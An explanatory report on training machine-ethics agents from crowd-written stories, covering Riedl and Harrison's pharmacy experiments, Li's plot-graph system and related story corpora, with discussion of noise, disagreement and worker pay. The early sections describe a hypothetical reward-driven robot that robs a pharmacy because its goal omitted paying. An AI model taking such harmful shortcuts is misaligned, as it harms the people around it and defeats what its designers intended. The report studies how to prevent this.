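# Crowd-written stories as training data for machine ethics, and the noise in them

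## What does it mean to teach a machine ethics with crowd-written stories?

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to build agents (programs or robots that choose their own actions) that behave in ways people would find acceptable. In 2016, Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of the Georgia Institute of Technology proposed using stories to teach such agents. Researchers pay crowd workers, people who do small jobs through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, to write short accounts of an everyday activity like eating at a restaurant. Software merges the accounts into one general description of the activity, and an agent then learns by trial and error to follow it.

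The usual example is a robot told only to pick up a prescription as quickly as possible. Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), the press release that announced the work, lists three things the robot might do: rob the pharmacy and run, deal politely with the pharmacist, or wait in line. Robbery is the fastest and cheapest, so a robot that optimises for speed will choose it. Riedl and Harrison call such conduct "psychotic-appearing". It results from incomplete instructions rather than malice, since the person who gave them took paying for granted and didn't mention it.

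Value alignment means getting an agent's goals to match human ones, but researchers differ on how much the term should demand. Riedl and Harrison's workshop paper, *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016), gives a very strict definition, under which an aligned agent can pursue only goals that benefit humans. Riedl set a lower standard in a later talk, summarised in the National Academies' *Use of Machine Learning for Privacy Ethics*. He distinguished a strong form of alignment, in which a robot never harms anyone even by accident, from a weak form, in which it shares our values and behaves accordingly. He thought the strong form close to impossible. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) define alignment as a continuing process between people and machines that has to balance the conflicting demands of different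 groups. Almost nobody disagrees about robbing pharmacies, which makes that example quickly convincing but also a bit too easy.

Even with a rule against stealing, the robot would need a rule against cutting in line, another against taking a different customer's bag, and so on. Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, argues that nobody can write out a comprehensive set of values by hand for anything as complicated as the real world. General rules don't solve the problem either. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbid harm to humans, but Riedl complained in the National Academies talk that they never define harm, which might be physical, psychological or both.

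This is a good argument against a complete list of rules for life in general, but a weaker one against a list of twenty rules for a robot that only visits pharmacies. According to Georgia Tech, the story technique works best for robots like this, which have a limited purpose but have to deal with people. For such robots, the better argument for stories is that they are cheap and easy to supply, since far more people can describe a trip to the pharmacy than can program a robot.

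### Reinforcement learning in brief

The story-trained agents all learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with numerical scores. *Towards Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) simulates the errand in Pharmacy World, a small grid containing a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent has to come home with drugs, preferably strong ones. To buy strong drugs, it needs money from the bank and a prescription from the doctor or the clinic, and each medical examination has a one in four chance of not producing a prescription. The agent needs only money to buy weak drugs, and it can also steal.

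A *state* is the situation at a given moment, including where the agent is and what it carries. An *action* is anything the agent can do in that state, such as moving left, entering the bank or picking up the drugs. After each action the agent receives a number called a *reward*, which is set by the reward function. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. Textbooks describe this setup as a Markov decision process, written ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩, where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, T gives the probability of reaching each next state, R is the reward function, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less.

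The agent wants, in the thin sense that its training pushes it that way, the largest total of discounted rewards:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Harrison and Riedl used a standard method called Q-learning. The agent keeps a running estimate, Q(s, a), of the total it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. Each time it tries something, receives reward r and lands in a new state s′, it corrects the estimate:

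Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available to the agent in the new state. The bracket is the difference between the estimate based on the agent's latest step and its previous estimate, and α sets how much of that difference is added to the previous estimate. After enough attempts, the agent can choose the action with the highest Q in every state.

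An example with invented numbers shows why the agent steals. Suppose it earns 20 for arriving home with the drugs and loses 1 for every step, with no discounting. If theft takes 8 steps and an honest purchase takes 14, theft totals 12 and buying totals 6. Adding a reward of 10 for paying raises the total for buying to 16, so the agent pays. Adding only 5 raises it to 11, so the agent still steals, even though its designers have rewarded paying. Stories are meant to supply these extra rewards, but the example suggests that putting rewards in the right place won't be enough if they are too small.

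### Demonstrations and inferred rewards

Stories are one of several ways to show an agent what to do. The most direct is demonstration, in which a person performs the task and the agent imitates them. Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl point out in *Learning from Stories* that a demonstration usually has to be a complete run through the agent's own environment, so the demonstrator must already know that environment. Many demonstrations also require physical movement, which rules out some elderly and disabled people as teachers. People can tell a story without knowing the agent's environment or being able to perform the task physically.

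Inverse reinforcement learning goes further than imitation. It infers the reward function that best explains recorded behaviour, looking for a reward that would reproduce it. Harrison and Riedl also turn examples into rewards, but they treat the stories as defining a range of acceptable behaviour and accept anything within it. If some customers in the stories go to the bank first and others see the doctor first, the agent may take whichever order is quicker.

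*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) reports an argument by Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz that inferring norms from behaviour cannot, by itself, recover norms with a complicated temporal structure unless each state contains enough of the agent's history. For example, if the norm is "pay before you leave", an agent standing outside the shop with a bag of pills looks the same whether or not it paid, unless the state records the payment. Stories don't solve this problem, but they at least record the order of events.

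Riedl adds that a written story can state what a character is thinking, which no recording of behaviour shows, and can cover situations that the agent has never met. Riedl also acknowledges that stories contain actions the agent cannot perform, and that writers skip whatever doesn't matter to the story and jump about in time. According to the 2017 ethics-shaping paper, stories are unlikely to contain enough detail for a skill like driving a car. That seems right, but it limits the method less than it might appear to, because reinforcement learning can work out the small movements between story events, and the stories need only show which events belong.

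### What Riedl and Harrison argued, and what they tested

The 2016 workshop paper hypothesizes that an artificial intelligence able to read and understand stories can learn the values tacitly held by the culture those stories come from. The reasoning is that programmers cannot list human values exhaustively, so a machine has to learn them. People put their values into the stories they tell, mostly without meaning to, because their characters behave as people in that culture expect. On this view, a machine that learns the patterns in that behaviour also learns the values. Riedl calls this process machine enculturation. The stories he has in mind range from the fable of George Washington confessing to chopping down the cherry tree to an account of a character eating at a restaurant.

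Riedl concedes in the position paper that computers will probably need human-level comprehension of narrative to extract values from literature, since texts rarely state them. No computer had it in 2016. Literature is also full of characters nobody should copy, and of characters like Robin Hood, whom readers admire for robbing others. Even a computer that understood stories perfectly would learn only what a culture treats as normal, which may not be right.

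The tests were far more modest. The workshop paper's abstract describes "preliminary work" on a reward signal that prevents psychotic-appearing behaviour. Vice's *If We Don’t Want AI to Be Evil*, an article based on an interview with Riedl, reports that the task was a simulation and that the stories were made for the experiment and dealt only with going to the pharmacy. In their companion paper on the Pharmacy World test, Harrison and Riedl describe drawing a general outline of the errand by hand, as a diagram from which a program could generate 213 acceptable stories. After training, the agent bought its drugs whether both examinations failed, only the first failed or the first succeeded. Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl later repeated the exercise, again with 213 stories of their own, explaining that earlier work had already evaluated the cleaning of real ones.

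No crowd worker wrote anything for these Pharmacy World tests, and nothing in the agent's training was noisy. The researchers included paying in the stories, and the agent paid. This shows that a reward function based on a description of acceptable conduct can steer a learner away from theft without anyone writing a rule that forbids it. It is hardly evidence about culture, because the experiments left open whether an agent's rewards would still reflect the values in stories written by a few dozen strangers. In a passage of the workshop paper that Vice quotes, the researchers warned that extreme circumstances might still bring out the psychotic-appearing behaviour.

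### From scripts to crowds

The idea of describing an activity in general terms is much older than this work. In *Scripts, Plans, Goals, and Understanding* (1977), Roger Schank and Robert Abelson proposed that people understand everyday situations using scripts, which are stored accounts of how a familiar activity usually unfolds. In the restaurant script, a customer enters, sits down, orders, eats, pays and leaves. Someone who reads that Ana ordered soup and left a large tip will infer that she ate the soup, and a computer with the restaurant script can make the same inference.

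For decades researchers wrote such knowledge by hand, one situation at a time, so their programs worked only in the situations someone had written up. Later systems tried to learn it from large collections of text, such as news. But Riedl points out that a newspaper reports what made a bank robbery different from others and leaves out what all bank robberies share. Any story interesting enough to tell is an outlier in some way, so a program that reads thousands of them may never come across the ordinary case.

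One way round this is to pay people to write typical stories. Boyang Li, Stephen Lee-Urban, George Johnston and Riedl did so in *Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs* (2013). They asked crowd workers for typical stories about a named situation and combined them into a plot graph, a diagram of the events, the order they must follow and which of them exclude each other. They used it to generate fiction. Three years later, Riedl and Harrison treated the same structure as a guide to conduct and built the Quixote system to turn it into rewards. Omissions matter more in this use, because an agent trained on a plot graph that leaves out paying may steal, whereas a story generated from the same graph would only be slightly odd.

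Later work used stories from sources other than the crowd. *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) took its data from *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip about a rude boy and a polite one. *Story Shaping* (2023) had an agent reward itself for following an example story. As of 2026, the crowd-written method is a decade old, but it is still useful to study because a reader can follow every step from a worker's sentence to an agent's reward.

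### Noise and disagreement

Harrison and Riedl expect a crowdsourced collection of stories to be "very noisy", because writers skip events, use different words for the same event, make mistakes, and include things that make no sense in the scenario. They also observe that people can tell many different stories about one task and all be correct. This report therefore distinguishes noise from disagreement. *Noise* is variation that does not reflect the activity or norm to be learned, such as a slip, careless work, or an omission like forgetting to mention the till. *Disagreement* occurs when workers answer sincerely and carefully but still give different answers. For example, two workers may differ, without either making a mistake, over whether a parent with a feverish child may ask to go to the front of the line.

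Collecting more stories reduces the effect of careless mistakes but doesn't resolve disagreements about what is right. Suppose each worker has a 20% chance of carelessly leaving out the payment, independently of the others. A single story then misses it one time in five, but a majority of eleven stories misses it only about 1.2% of the time. Now suppose that 60% of people think the parent may skip the line and 40% think not. Asking a thousand workers instead of eleven measures that split more exactly but doesn't change it. With more workers, a majority vote will return "allowed" more reliably, and it will discard the view of the 40% as if it were a mistake.

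A better algorithm can't settle which of these views an agent should follow. DeepMind (2020) makes the general point that technical work alone cannot settle which values are right to build in. Riedl told the National Academies audience that different cultures will need different agents. Separate agents would help only if people within a culture mostly agree, and a crowdsourcing platform doesn't sort its workers by culture.

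The calculation for careless omissions also assumes that workers leave events out independently, which makes the stories seem more reliable than they are. People leave out what they expect the reader to know already, so the norms that everybody shares are the most likely to go missing. If most workers find paying too obvious to mention, a larger crowd makes its absence more certain. In the finished collection, an event that appears in only some stories may be too obvious to mention, optional, or a matter of real disagreement, and a researcher cannot tell which from the count alone.

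## How do workers write the stories, and what goes wrong?

Whether the stories mention paying depends partly on how researchers word their request. *Crowdsourcing Narrative Intelligence* (Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues, 2012) established the method for the plot-graph work. The researchers gave workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a situation, such as going to a fast-food restaurant, and a set of named characters, such as a customer and a cashier. Each worker wrote a short account of a typical visit in chronological order, with one activity per sentence. Each story cost about $0.60.

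In one of the two sample stories the researchers print, John drives to the restaurant, stands in line, orders, waits for his food, sits down and eats. In the other, Mary looks at the menu, decides, orders a burger, finds a seat and has her meal. Neither of them pays. Both samples break off after the meal, so a payment might come later, though fast-food customers usually pay before they eat. Other workers must have included payment, because "pay for food" appears in the script the researchers built from all 30 stories.

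Li and colleagues asked for stories rather than rules or diagrams. Almost anyone can easily supply a story, and they thought stories would probably also draw out knowledge that experts have but find hard to put into words. For a rare subject such as submarine accidents, they thought a researcher might have to collect the stories from experts.

### What the restrictions spare the computer

The software of the time relied on a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, which handled long or tangled sentences poorly. The instructions therefore ask workers to write in a way that makes parsing easier. Li's doctoral thesis, *Learning Knowledge to Support Domain-Independent Narrative Intelligence* (2015), gives the fullest version of these instructions. Workers see a prompt such as "John and Sally went on a date at a movie theater" and write 10 to 20 sentences covering the whole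 outing.

Workers repeat the characters' names and never use pronouns, so a program doesn't have to work out who each pronoun refers to. In "Sally gave John the bag and he thanked her", for example, it would have to match "he" to John and "her" to Sally. Researchers call this co-reference resolution, and a mistake in it could swap the robber and the bank clerk.

Workers must describe only one activity per sentence so that the program can treat each sentence as one step. If a worker wrote that John sat down and ate, the program would have to detect the two steps and split them correctly. Workers are also limited to one verb per sentence for the same reason, since the verb usually names the activity. Direct speech can break the one-verb rule without the writer noticing. If John says "pass me the salt", the sentence has two verbs, and only "says" describes what John is doing.

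Conditionals cause a different problem. "If the line was long, John used the drive-through" leaves open whether John used it, and a list of steps has no place for a step that may not have happened. The past tense helps a little, because a parser is less likely to mistake "purchased" for a noun than "purchase". Because the story is told in chronological order, the program can take the order of events from the order of the sentences.

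Li did not expect every worker to follow all the rules. Li corrected small mistakes by hand, such as a misspelling or a stray pronoun, and rejected stories with too many violations without paying their writers. The corpora (the finished collections of text) are therefore cleaner than what the workers originally wrote.

### How large the collections are

The 2012 paper used 30 fast-food stories averaging 7.6 steps and 68 stories about a cinema date averaging 11. A companion paper, Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues' *Automatically Learning to Tell Stories about Social Situations from the Crowd*, used the same fast-food stories but only 38 stories about the cinema date. By the time of the thesis there were nine collections, including 60 stories about a bank robbery.

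For each one, Li sorted the sentences by hand into groups that described the same event, and counted the sentences that fitted no group. Li calls these "noisy", using the word broadly to cover asides, scenery and things that only one writer thought of, as well as mistakes.

| Activity | Stories | Mean steps per story | Sentences that fit no shared event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-food restaurant | 30 | 6.9 | 2.7% |
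| Pumping gas | 59 | 14.3 | 6.7% |
| Buying medicine at a pharmacy | 69 | 12.6 | 17.0% |
| Cinema date | 78 | 11.2 | 20.9% |
| Bank robbery | 60 | 11.8 | 22.6% |
| Airport procedures | 61 | 15.1 | 27.3% |
| A wife catching her husband in an affair | 79 | 15.0 | 40.2% |
| Making coffee | 36 | 11.9 | 42.1% |
| Wedding proposal | 37 | 13.0 | 49.7% |

Pumping gas has a procedure that the pump more or less enforces, and its stories are clean. Nearly half the sentences about wedding proposals match nothing that other writers described. Coffee stories are noisy too, perhaps because there are so many ways to make coffee. Both coffee and proposals also have small collections, in which an unusual event is less likely to find a match. Even so, the affair and the proposal are the two activities in the list that depend most on feelings and obligations, and both are among the three noisiest, which is a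 problem for anyone who wants to move from stories about fast food to stories about ethics.

The list also includes real crowd-written stories about a pharmacy, although the Pharmacy World agents learned from a hand-drawn outline. About one in six sentences in the crowd-written stories would have been useless to the agents.

Li found that 60 to 80 stories were enough for an activity with 40 to 50 events, at a total cost of about $36 to $80. More stories keep adding material for a while. Stories about a cinema date contained 71 different verbs in a set of 38, 105 in a set of 68, and 108 in a set of 78. These counts are only a rough guide, since the thesis gives lower figures for the fast-food collection than the 2012 papers do, even though the number of stories is the same. Hand-editing may explain the difference.

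Two of the bank robbery stories show the gaps the researchers had to work with. In the first, John pulls out a gun and asks for the money, Sally starts to cry, and the police arrive and take John away, although nobody has called them. This story has only eight sentences, two short of the minimum. In the second, which has 14 sentences, John hands Sally a note and shows her the gun. Sally fills a bag and triggers the silent alarm, and John thanks her and leaves, but no police appear. The alarm in the second story would explain the police in the first, which is a fair argument for combining them, but the combined account has to allow for two endings.

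### Earlier and larger script collections

Regneri, Koller and Pinkal paid Mechanical Turk workers for accounts of ordinary life before Li's group did. Their 2010 paper, *Learning Script Knowledge with Web Experiments*, describes asking 25 people about each of 22 activities, from scrambling eggs to weddings. The workers wrote bullet-point-style lists of 5 to 16 events in order of time. They could skip an activity if they said why, and did so 57 times, mostly because they did not know how to do it. They skipped creating a homepage most often and never skipped scrambling eggs.

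The researchers accepted anyone, including people who were not native speakers of English, and had to discard 15% of the lists, leaving 493. Some of the discarded lists were in broken English, some showed that the worker had misunderstood the activity, and some were out of order.

Wanzare, Zarcone and colleagues, a later group at the same university, tightened the procedure in *DeScript*. They collected about 100 lists for each of 40 activities from 320 native English speakers. They ran a pilot first, kept the limit of 5 to 16 events per list, and let each worker write only one list per activity so that no one person's habits could dominate. They removed 7% of the lists because the language was unclear or the worker had misunderstood the task.

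The sister project, *InScript* (Modi, Anikina and colleagues, 2017), asked 190 workers in the United States for proper stories of at least 150 words, each recounting a real experience such as a bus ride or a haircut. After trying several sets of instructions, the researchers asked workers to write as if explaining the activity to a child, which produced fairly simple and explicit stories. They collected 1,000 stories and discarded 9%.

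Full stories contain more material than lists do, and more of it is irrelevant. An average InScript story has 32 verbs, not counting auxiliaries and similar verbs, and only 58% of them describe an event that belongs to the activity. InScript's vocabulary is also more varied than DeScript's for all ten activities that the two collections share. Li's format falls between lists and full stories, since its workers write complete sentences about named people but may not write them freely.

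### Asking for a right and a wrong version

These collections all record what usually happens, but for *Moral Stories*, Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020) asked workers to write a right and a wrong way through the same situation. Each worker saw three norms, which are short rules of conduct, and chose one to write about. The norms came from an older crowdsourced collection, and the researchers left out any that were controversial or had no moral content. *Moral Stories* therefore shows little about norms on which people disagree.

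Every story has seven sentences, which give the norm, the situation, what the main character wants, a moral action and its consequence, and an immoral action and its consequence. Both actions have to achieve the character's aim. In one story, James wants to tire out his border collie. He can walk her on a leash for an hour, and she flops down at home, or he can let her run loose, and she jumps on a pedestrian who threatens to call animal control. The pharmacy problem has the same structure, since stealing and buying both get the drugs and only the norm separates them. In the fast-food stories, by contrast, nobody does anything wrong on purpose, and a program has to infer that walking out without paying is bad from its absence in the stories.

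Emelin and colleagues told workers not to use morally charged words such as "steal" or "assaulted" when describing the actions, so that a program couldn't sort good from bad by vocabulary alone. To see whether the ban had worked, they trained a language model to label an action as moral or immoral without seeing the norm or the situation. It was right 84% of the time on stories with unfamiliar norms and 79% of the time on the stories with the fewest telltale words. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Workers had evidently still used some telltale words, but most of the model's success did not depend on them.

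The writers also nearly always made good acts turn out well and bad acts badly, which the ban did not address. When the model was also given the norm, the situation and the consequence, it scored 99%, and it did almost as well with the consequence as its only extra information. It only had to detect whether the ending was happy. Emelin and colleagues suggest that this pattern is mostly true to life. That seems to overstate it, since someone who owns up to an expensive mistake often suffers for it, and an agent that had learned to recognise good conduct by its results would get that case wrong.

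### Which flaws are mistakes

Much of the trouble in these collections comes from competent workers writing the way people normally do. Skipped steps are the clearest example, and probably the most serious for ethics. Modi and colleagues found that more than a third of the workers who described a flight mentioned fastening their seat belts but none mentioned unfastening them, so an agent that took the stories literally would stay buckled in after landing.

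Modi and colleagues don't treat this as an error. They think a script contains the steps that stand out in people's minds and needn't list every step that is logically necessary. That is right for a human reader, but a machine has only the text. It is unclear why one half of the seat-belt routine stands out and the other doesn't. Cabin crew tell passengers to buckle up, so perhaps people are more likely to remember rules that someone enforces aloud than rules they follow silently. If so, stories are more likely to include "wait your turn" than "don't walk out with the goods", but that is a guess.

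Workers still leave out events when told to be thorough. In early trials, Li noticed that people wrote either that a customer found a table or that the customer sat down, but not both, because one implies the other. Li then used those two events in the instructions as an example of what not to leave out, but this had limited effect.

Writers also begin and end their stories in different places. One account of a restaurant visit starts with the drive there and another with the menu. Neither is wrong, since nobody told the writers where a visit begins, but this leaves fewer sentences about the start and end of an activity than about the middle. Li and colleagues had the most difficulty ordering events at the start and end. Some manners, such as clearing the tray after a fast-food meal, come at the end of an activity. Only one of the four fast-food lists that Regneri and colleagues print side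 by side includes this step, and its writer is one of the few who continued past the meal.

Workers often describe the same event in different words. These differences aren't errors, and people understand them easily, but they cause a lot of trouble for software that has to match the descriptions. In the lists that Regneri and colleagues collected, 93% of the event descriptions occurred only once. For example, one worker writes "tell cashier your order" and another writes "place an order". Workers also choose different levels of detail, so one list may just mention paying the bill, while another includes hearing the total, swiping a card, putting it away and taking the receipt. Sometimes descriptions can only be matched by knowing the activity. Wanzare and colleagues grouped "scan bus pass", "pay for fare" and "show driver ticket" together because all three serve the same purpose on a bus.

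An unusual order of steps isn't always a mistake. It is one if a writer remembers the payment late and adds it after the customer has gone home, and Regneri and colleagues discarded lists that weren't in chronological order. But a cook can preheat the oven before or after mixing the cake. When Li and colleagues asked workers which of two cinema-date events was more likely to come first, the workers were unanimous on only 29% of the pairs. Two different orders in the data therefore don't necessarily mean that one is wrong. The difference matters for an agent in a shop, which can choose an item before or after reading the prices but must pay before leaving.

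Even when every story is sound, a collection can mix different versions of the same activity. "Going to a fast-food restaurant" covers both eating inside and using the drive-through. Some of the 30 workers described one and some the other, and the script that Li and colleagues first built from their stories let a customer both drive up to the window and sit down at a table. The problem came from the prompt and from the way the program merged the stories. A narrower prompt would have avoided it, but each version would then have needed a separate collection. Later software could keep such versions apart.

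Workers also include material that doesn't belong. Bus passengers in DeScript "pray your bus is on time", and one worker advises them to sing if desired. Wanzare and colleagues excluded about 10.5% of the event descriptions in the part of the collection that experts sorted by hand, either because they had nothing to do with the activity or because only one person had mentioned them. An agent loses nothing if a program deletes the prayer, which is a joke or a mood. But a program that filters by frequency will also delete rare events that may matter. In the cinema stories of Li and colleagues, "Sally slaps John" is rare and isn't part of a typical date, but it may well be how one writer showed that John had done something unacceptable.

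People don't always agree on what is irrelevant either. Four annotators who labelled the same InScript stories agreed more on which event a sentence described than on whether it described an event in the activity.

Of the flaws listed, only careless work is always an error. It includes broken English, answers to a different question and ordinary slips, and the discard rates of 7% to 15% in the script collections roughly indicate how common it is. Some still gets through, such as the norm in the story about James and his dog, which says that people should keep their pets "on a leech". Emelin and colleagues trained text generators on such stories, and when they prompted one for something immoral for James to do, it produced a sentence in which he put the collie on a leech. This mistake is harmless because it is absurd, but a missing "not" would spread just as easily and be harder to spot.

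### What the instructions do to the stories

The restrictions remove some of these flaws. They eliminate pronouns and reduce tangled sentences, and a fixed cast prevents one worker from calling a character a cashier while another calls the same character a waiter. Asking for a complete, chronological account presumably also reduces flashbacks and missing endings. But the restrictions also change what the workers can express.

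The stories mostly leave out characters' motives. Li describes the language of the corpora as "simple and bland", and the rules for workers make that hard to avoid. "John waited because the woman ahead of him had been there first" has too many verbs, so the worker writes that John waited in line. This weakens one of the arguments for using stories instead of recorded behaviour, which was that a story can state what a character is thinking.

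The ban on conditionals also makes exceptions to norms hard to record, because people usually state them as conditionals, such as "you wait your turn unless someone is seriously ill." A worker can't write that sentence, and can only show the exception by telling a whole story in which somebody is ill. Hardly anyone will, since the prompt asks for a typical visit. Discouraging direct speech is a smaller loss, although much of politeness is in what people say, and a story that only reports that someone said thank you leaves out how they said it.

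Workers have to write events one after another, so the text also doesn't show whether two events happen at the same time or can happen in either order. In Li's example of the affair, the husband is in bed with another woman when his wife opens the door. In the fast-food stories, customers can pay before or after they receive the food.

Length limits can also cause omissions. One of the fast-food lists that Regneri and colleagues print is very detailed, with events such as finding the end of the line, listening to the cashier repeat the order, and standing off to the side. It stops at the drink, before the customer has eaten anything. The task allowed sixteen events and the drink is the sixteenth, so the writer, the most careful of those shown, seems to have run out of room.

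Li later paid for a second round of writing to make the stories less bland. Each worker saw the events of a complete story and wrote a detailed description of every one, for $1. The instructions suggested mentioning intentions, facial expressions and actions, but did not require it. The sentences were about 14 words long, with more than two verbs each. One was "John opened the bank door while his heart was beating fast." Because each worker was describing an event already in the program, the program did not have to interpret the sentence, and the writer could ignore the grammatical rules. Li did this only for the cinema date (20 new stories) and the robbery (10), and wanted the sentences for telling more entertaining fiction. The events still came from the first stories, so any norm their writers had left out would still be missing.

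### Pay, screening and careless work

Modi and colleagues paid $0.50 for a story that took a little over nine minutes on average, or about $3.20 an hour. Wanzare and colleagues paid $0.20 for a list that took just under three minutes, or about $4.30 an hour. Emelin and colleagues timed each batch and adjusted the pay so that the median worker earned more than $15 an hour, roughly double the US minimum wage.

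The researchers also did far more checking. Workers had to pass a qualification round before they could contribute. The researchers then reviewed a share of each person's stories at intervals, sent corrections, and dismissed people who kept ignoring them. A final validation round still cut about 14,000 stories to 12,000, a loss of roughly 14%, which is larger than in either of the cheaper collections.

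Good pay and screening may still help, since comparing these projects can't isolate their effect. A seven-sentence story with two plausible actions and two consequences is much harder to write than a list of the steps in taking a shower. Emelin and colleagues were also probably stricter about what they kept, and a discard rate depends on the researchers' standards as well as the workers' care. The case for paying workers properly doesn't depend on how much it improves the stories, but measuring the effect of better pay would require offering different rates for the same task and judging the results blind.

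How workers are paid may matter as much as how much they are paid. Li paid a flat price for each accepted story, so a worker who described every step earned no more than one who wrote the minimum. This rewards the omissions that the instructions try to prevent. Asking for much more effort is also risky. Li recounts an attempt by Weltman and colleagues to collect very detailed accounts of picture stories, including what caused what. Of the ten people who tried it, two never finished despite two hours' training, and four others "agreed to do the bare minimum".

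Careless answers are easier to catch when a question has a right answer. Li and colleagues paid 144 workers to judge the order of events in a cinema date. Each worker saw seven pairs of events, two of which were traps with an obvious answer, and the researchers discarded all the answers of anyone who got a trap wrong. Stories have no right answer to check against. A researcher can check a story's grammar, its length and whether it is about the right activity, but a short, dull, grammatical story that leaves out the step of paying will pass these checks, and a story that a worker had a language model write may pass too.

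Screening also affects who writes the stories. The 12,000 stories in Moral Stories came from only 130 people, an average of more than 90 each, whereas InScript's writers averaged about five. Emelin and colleagues note that 77% of the 130 were white and 98.5% lived in the United States. Writers with practice and regular feedback make fewer mistakes, but they also learn what the researchers like. Any habit they share, such as always giving good deeds a happy ending, will appear throughout the collection.

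## How are many imperfect stories combined into one account of an activity?

Li's group built a program, Scheherazade, that turns a few dozen stories about one activity into a plot graph. Li's thesis defines a plot graph as having five parts, written ⟨E, P, M, Eₒ, E꜀⟩. E is the set of events, such as ordering, paying and eating. P contains arrows between events, and each arrow means that one event must happen before another. M contains the pairs of events that can't both happen in the same story. Eₒ contains events that a character may skip, and E꜀ contains events that can happen only if the character has skipped an event in Eₒ.

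A plot graph looks like a flowchart, but an event with arrows from two earlier events can happen only after both of them, whereas in a flowchart either route would lead there. Suppose arrows run from ordering to paying and to waiting, and from both of those to eating. The customer can pay before or after waiting, but can't eat without paying. This suits norms well, because a compulsory step stays compulsory on every route unless another part of the graph removes it.

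The program has to find the events in the sentences, since it starts without a list of them. It then works out their order and, after that, separates the alternatives. Mistakes at each stage carry over to the next.

### Grouping sentences into events

The program first scores the similarity of every pair of sentences. A parser breaks each sentence into relations between two words. From "John handed Sally a note", for example, it extracts that "John" is the subject of "handed" and "note" is its direct object. The program compares subjects only with subjects and objects only with objects. It scores the similarity of words with WordNet, a database that arranges English words into categories. Two words score higher if they share a narrow category, so "burger" scores higher with "sandwich", which is also a kind of food, than with "car", which has little in common with it beyond being a thing.

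The program then pairs the relations in the two sentences to get the best total score, and averages the scores. Relations close to the main verb count for more. A pair has full weight if both relations involve the main verb directly, and a weight of about 0.67 if both are one step further away, so an adjective describing the note matters less than the note itself.

Grammar and meaning can't always tell events apart. People at a cinema wait in line for tickets and may wait again for popcorn, and a worker may describe both waits with the same sentence. The program therefore adds a smaller score based on how far through its story each sentence comes. This works well for fixed procedures, but Li acknowledges that the system can't identify events that happen more than once or at several points. That is a drawback for manners, since a polite customer may say thank you several times and at any point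 in a visit.

The program groups similar sentences using OPTICS, a standard algorithm that treats a group as a region where points lie close together. Each sentence is a point, and less similar sentences are further apart. The researcher sets the minimum group size. If it is four, OPTICS measures how far each sentence is from its third-nearest neighbour. It then visits the sentences one by one, always moving to the one that is easiest to reach, and records the distance. The distances stay small within a group and jump when the algorithm leaves it, so groups appear as valleys when the distances are plotted in order on a bar chart.

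The program treats a sentence outside every valley as an outlier and leaves it out. Many other methods would force it into the nearest group, which would be worse here because nearly half the sentences in the proposal stories match nothing.

Li and colleagues compared the program's groups with groups they had made by hand. Precision (P) is the share of the program's links between sentences that agree with the handmade groups, and recall (R) is the share of the handmade links that the program finds. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), so a low score on either lowers it.

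For the fast-food stories, precision was 0.880 and recall 0.688, giving an F1 of 0.772. For the cinema date, precision was 0.837 and recall 0.587, giving an F1 of 0.690. Without the position score, F1 would have been 0.746 and 0.631. Recall is low partly because the researchers set OPTICS to leave a sentence out rather than risk putting it in the wrong group.

Li argues that precision matters more than recall for this task. That seems right for generating fiction, because a group that mixes sentences about paying with sentences about eating would produce nonsense. It is less clear for learning norms, because every mention of paying that the program misses makes paying look rarer than it was in the stories.

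The other activities in the thesis mostly score lower. F1 is 0.617 for the pharmacy, 0.541 for the affair and 0.460 for coffee. Pumping gas scores only 0.519, although its stories are among the cleanest in the collection, so having few stray sentences doesn't guarantee good groups. Its score may be low because nearly every sentence mentions the same car, pump and nozzle.

None of these grouping errors reached the published plot graphs. Li and colleagues built theirs from the handmade groups, assuming that a second round of crowdsourcing could make the program's groups nearly perfect. The thesis does the same for the cinema date. Li, Lee-Urban and Riedl (2012), in *Toward Autonomous Crowd-Powered Creation of Interactive Narratives*, corrected the program's groups by hand before drawing a graph of a bank robbery. The graphs therefore show what the later stages can do when the groups are good,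 and the errors that follow are in addition to the grouping errors.

### Deciding which event comes first

To order two events, A and B, the program counts the stories that mention both. Let n be the number of such stories and k the number in which A comes first. If the order were random, each story would be like the toss of a fair coin, so the program asks whether k is too large for a coin. Li and colleagues print this formula in the 2012 paper, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i stories out of n:

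confidence = [C(n, 1) + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, k)] / 2ⁿ

The program draws an arrow from A to B if the confidence exceeds a threshold of about 0.7. Suppose five stories mention both events and A comes first in three. The confidence is (5 + 10 + 10)/32, or about 0.78, so the program draws the arrow and A must come before B. If four stories mention both and A comes first in two, the confidence is (4 + 6)/16, or about 0.63, so the program draws no arrow and either event can come first.

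A single extra story is therefore enough to make an optional order compulsory. This is very little evidence, since a fair coin gives at least three heads in five tosses half the time. Five stories can't split evenly, so the printed formula would impose an order on every pair of events that exactly five stories mention, even if people do them in either order.

The formula in Li's thesis is stricter because the sum stops at k − 1. The thesis recommends the same threshold of about 0.7, but the results are quite different:

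| Stories with A first – B first | 2012 formula | Thesis formula | Arrow from A to B at 0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 2012 only |
| 2–1 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 2012 only |
| 2–2 | 0.63 | 0.25 | Neither |
| 3–0 | 0.88 | 0.75 | Both |
| 3–2 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 2012 only |
| 4–1 | 0.94 | 0.78 | Both |

The thesis formula is probably the intended one. The 2012 paper states that any threshold above 0.5 prevents the program from putting both A before B and B before A. This holds for the thesis formula, but the printed formula gives 0.63 for both orders when four stories are evenly split. The thesis formula is also much closer to the usual statistical test.

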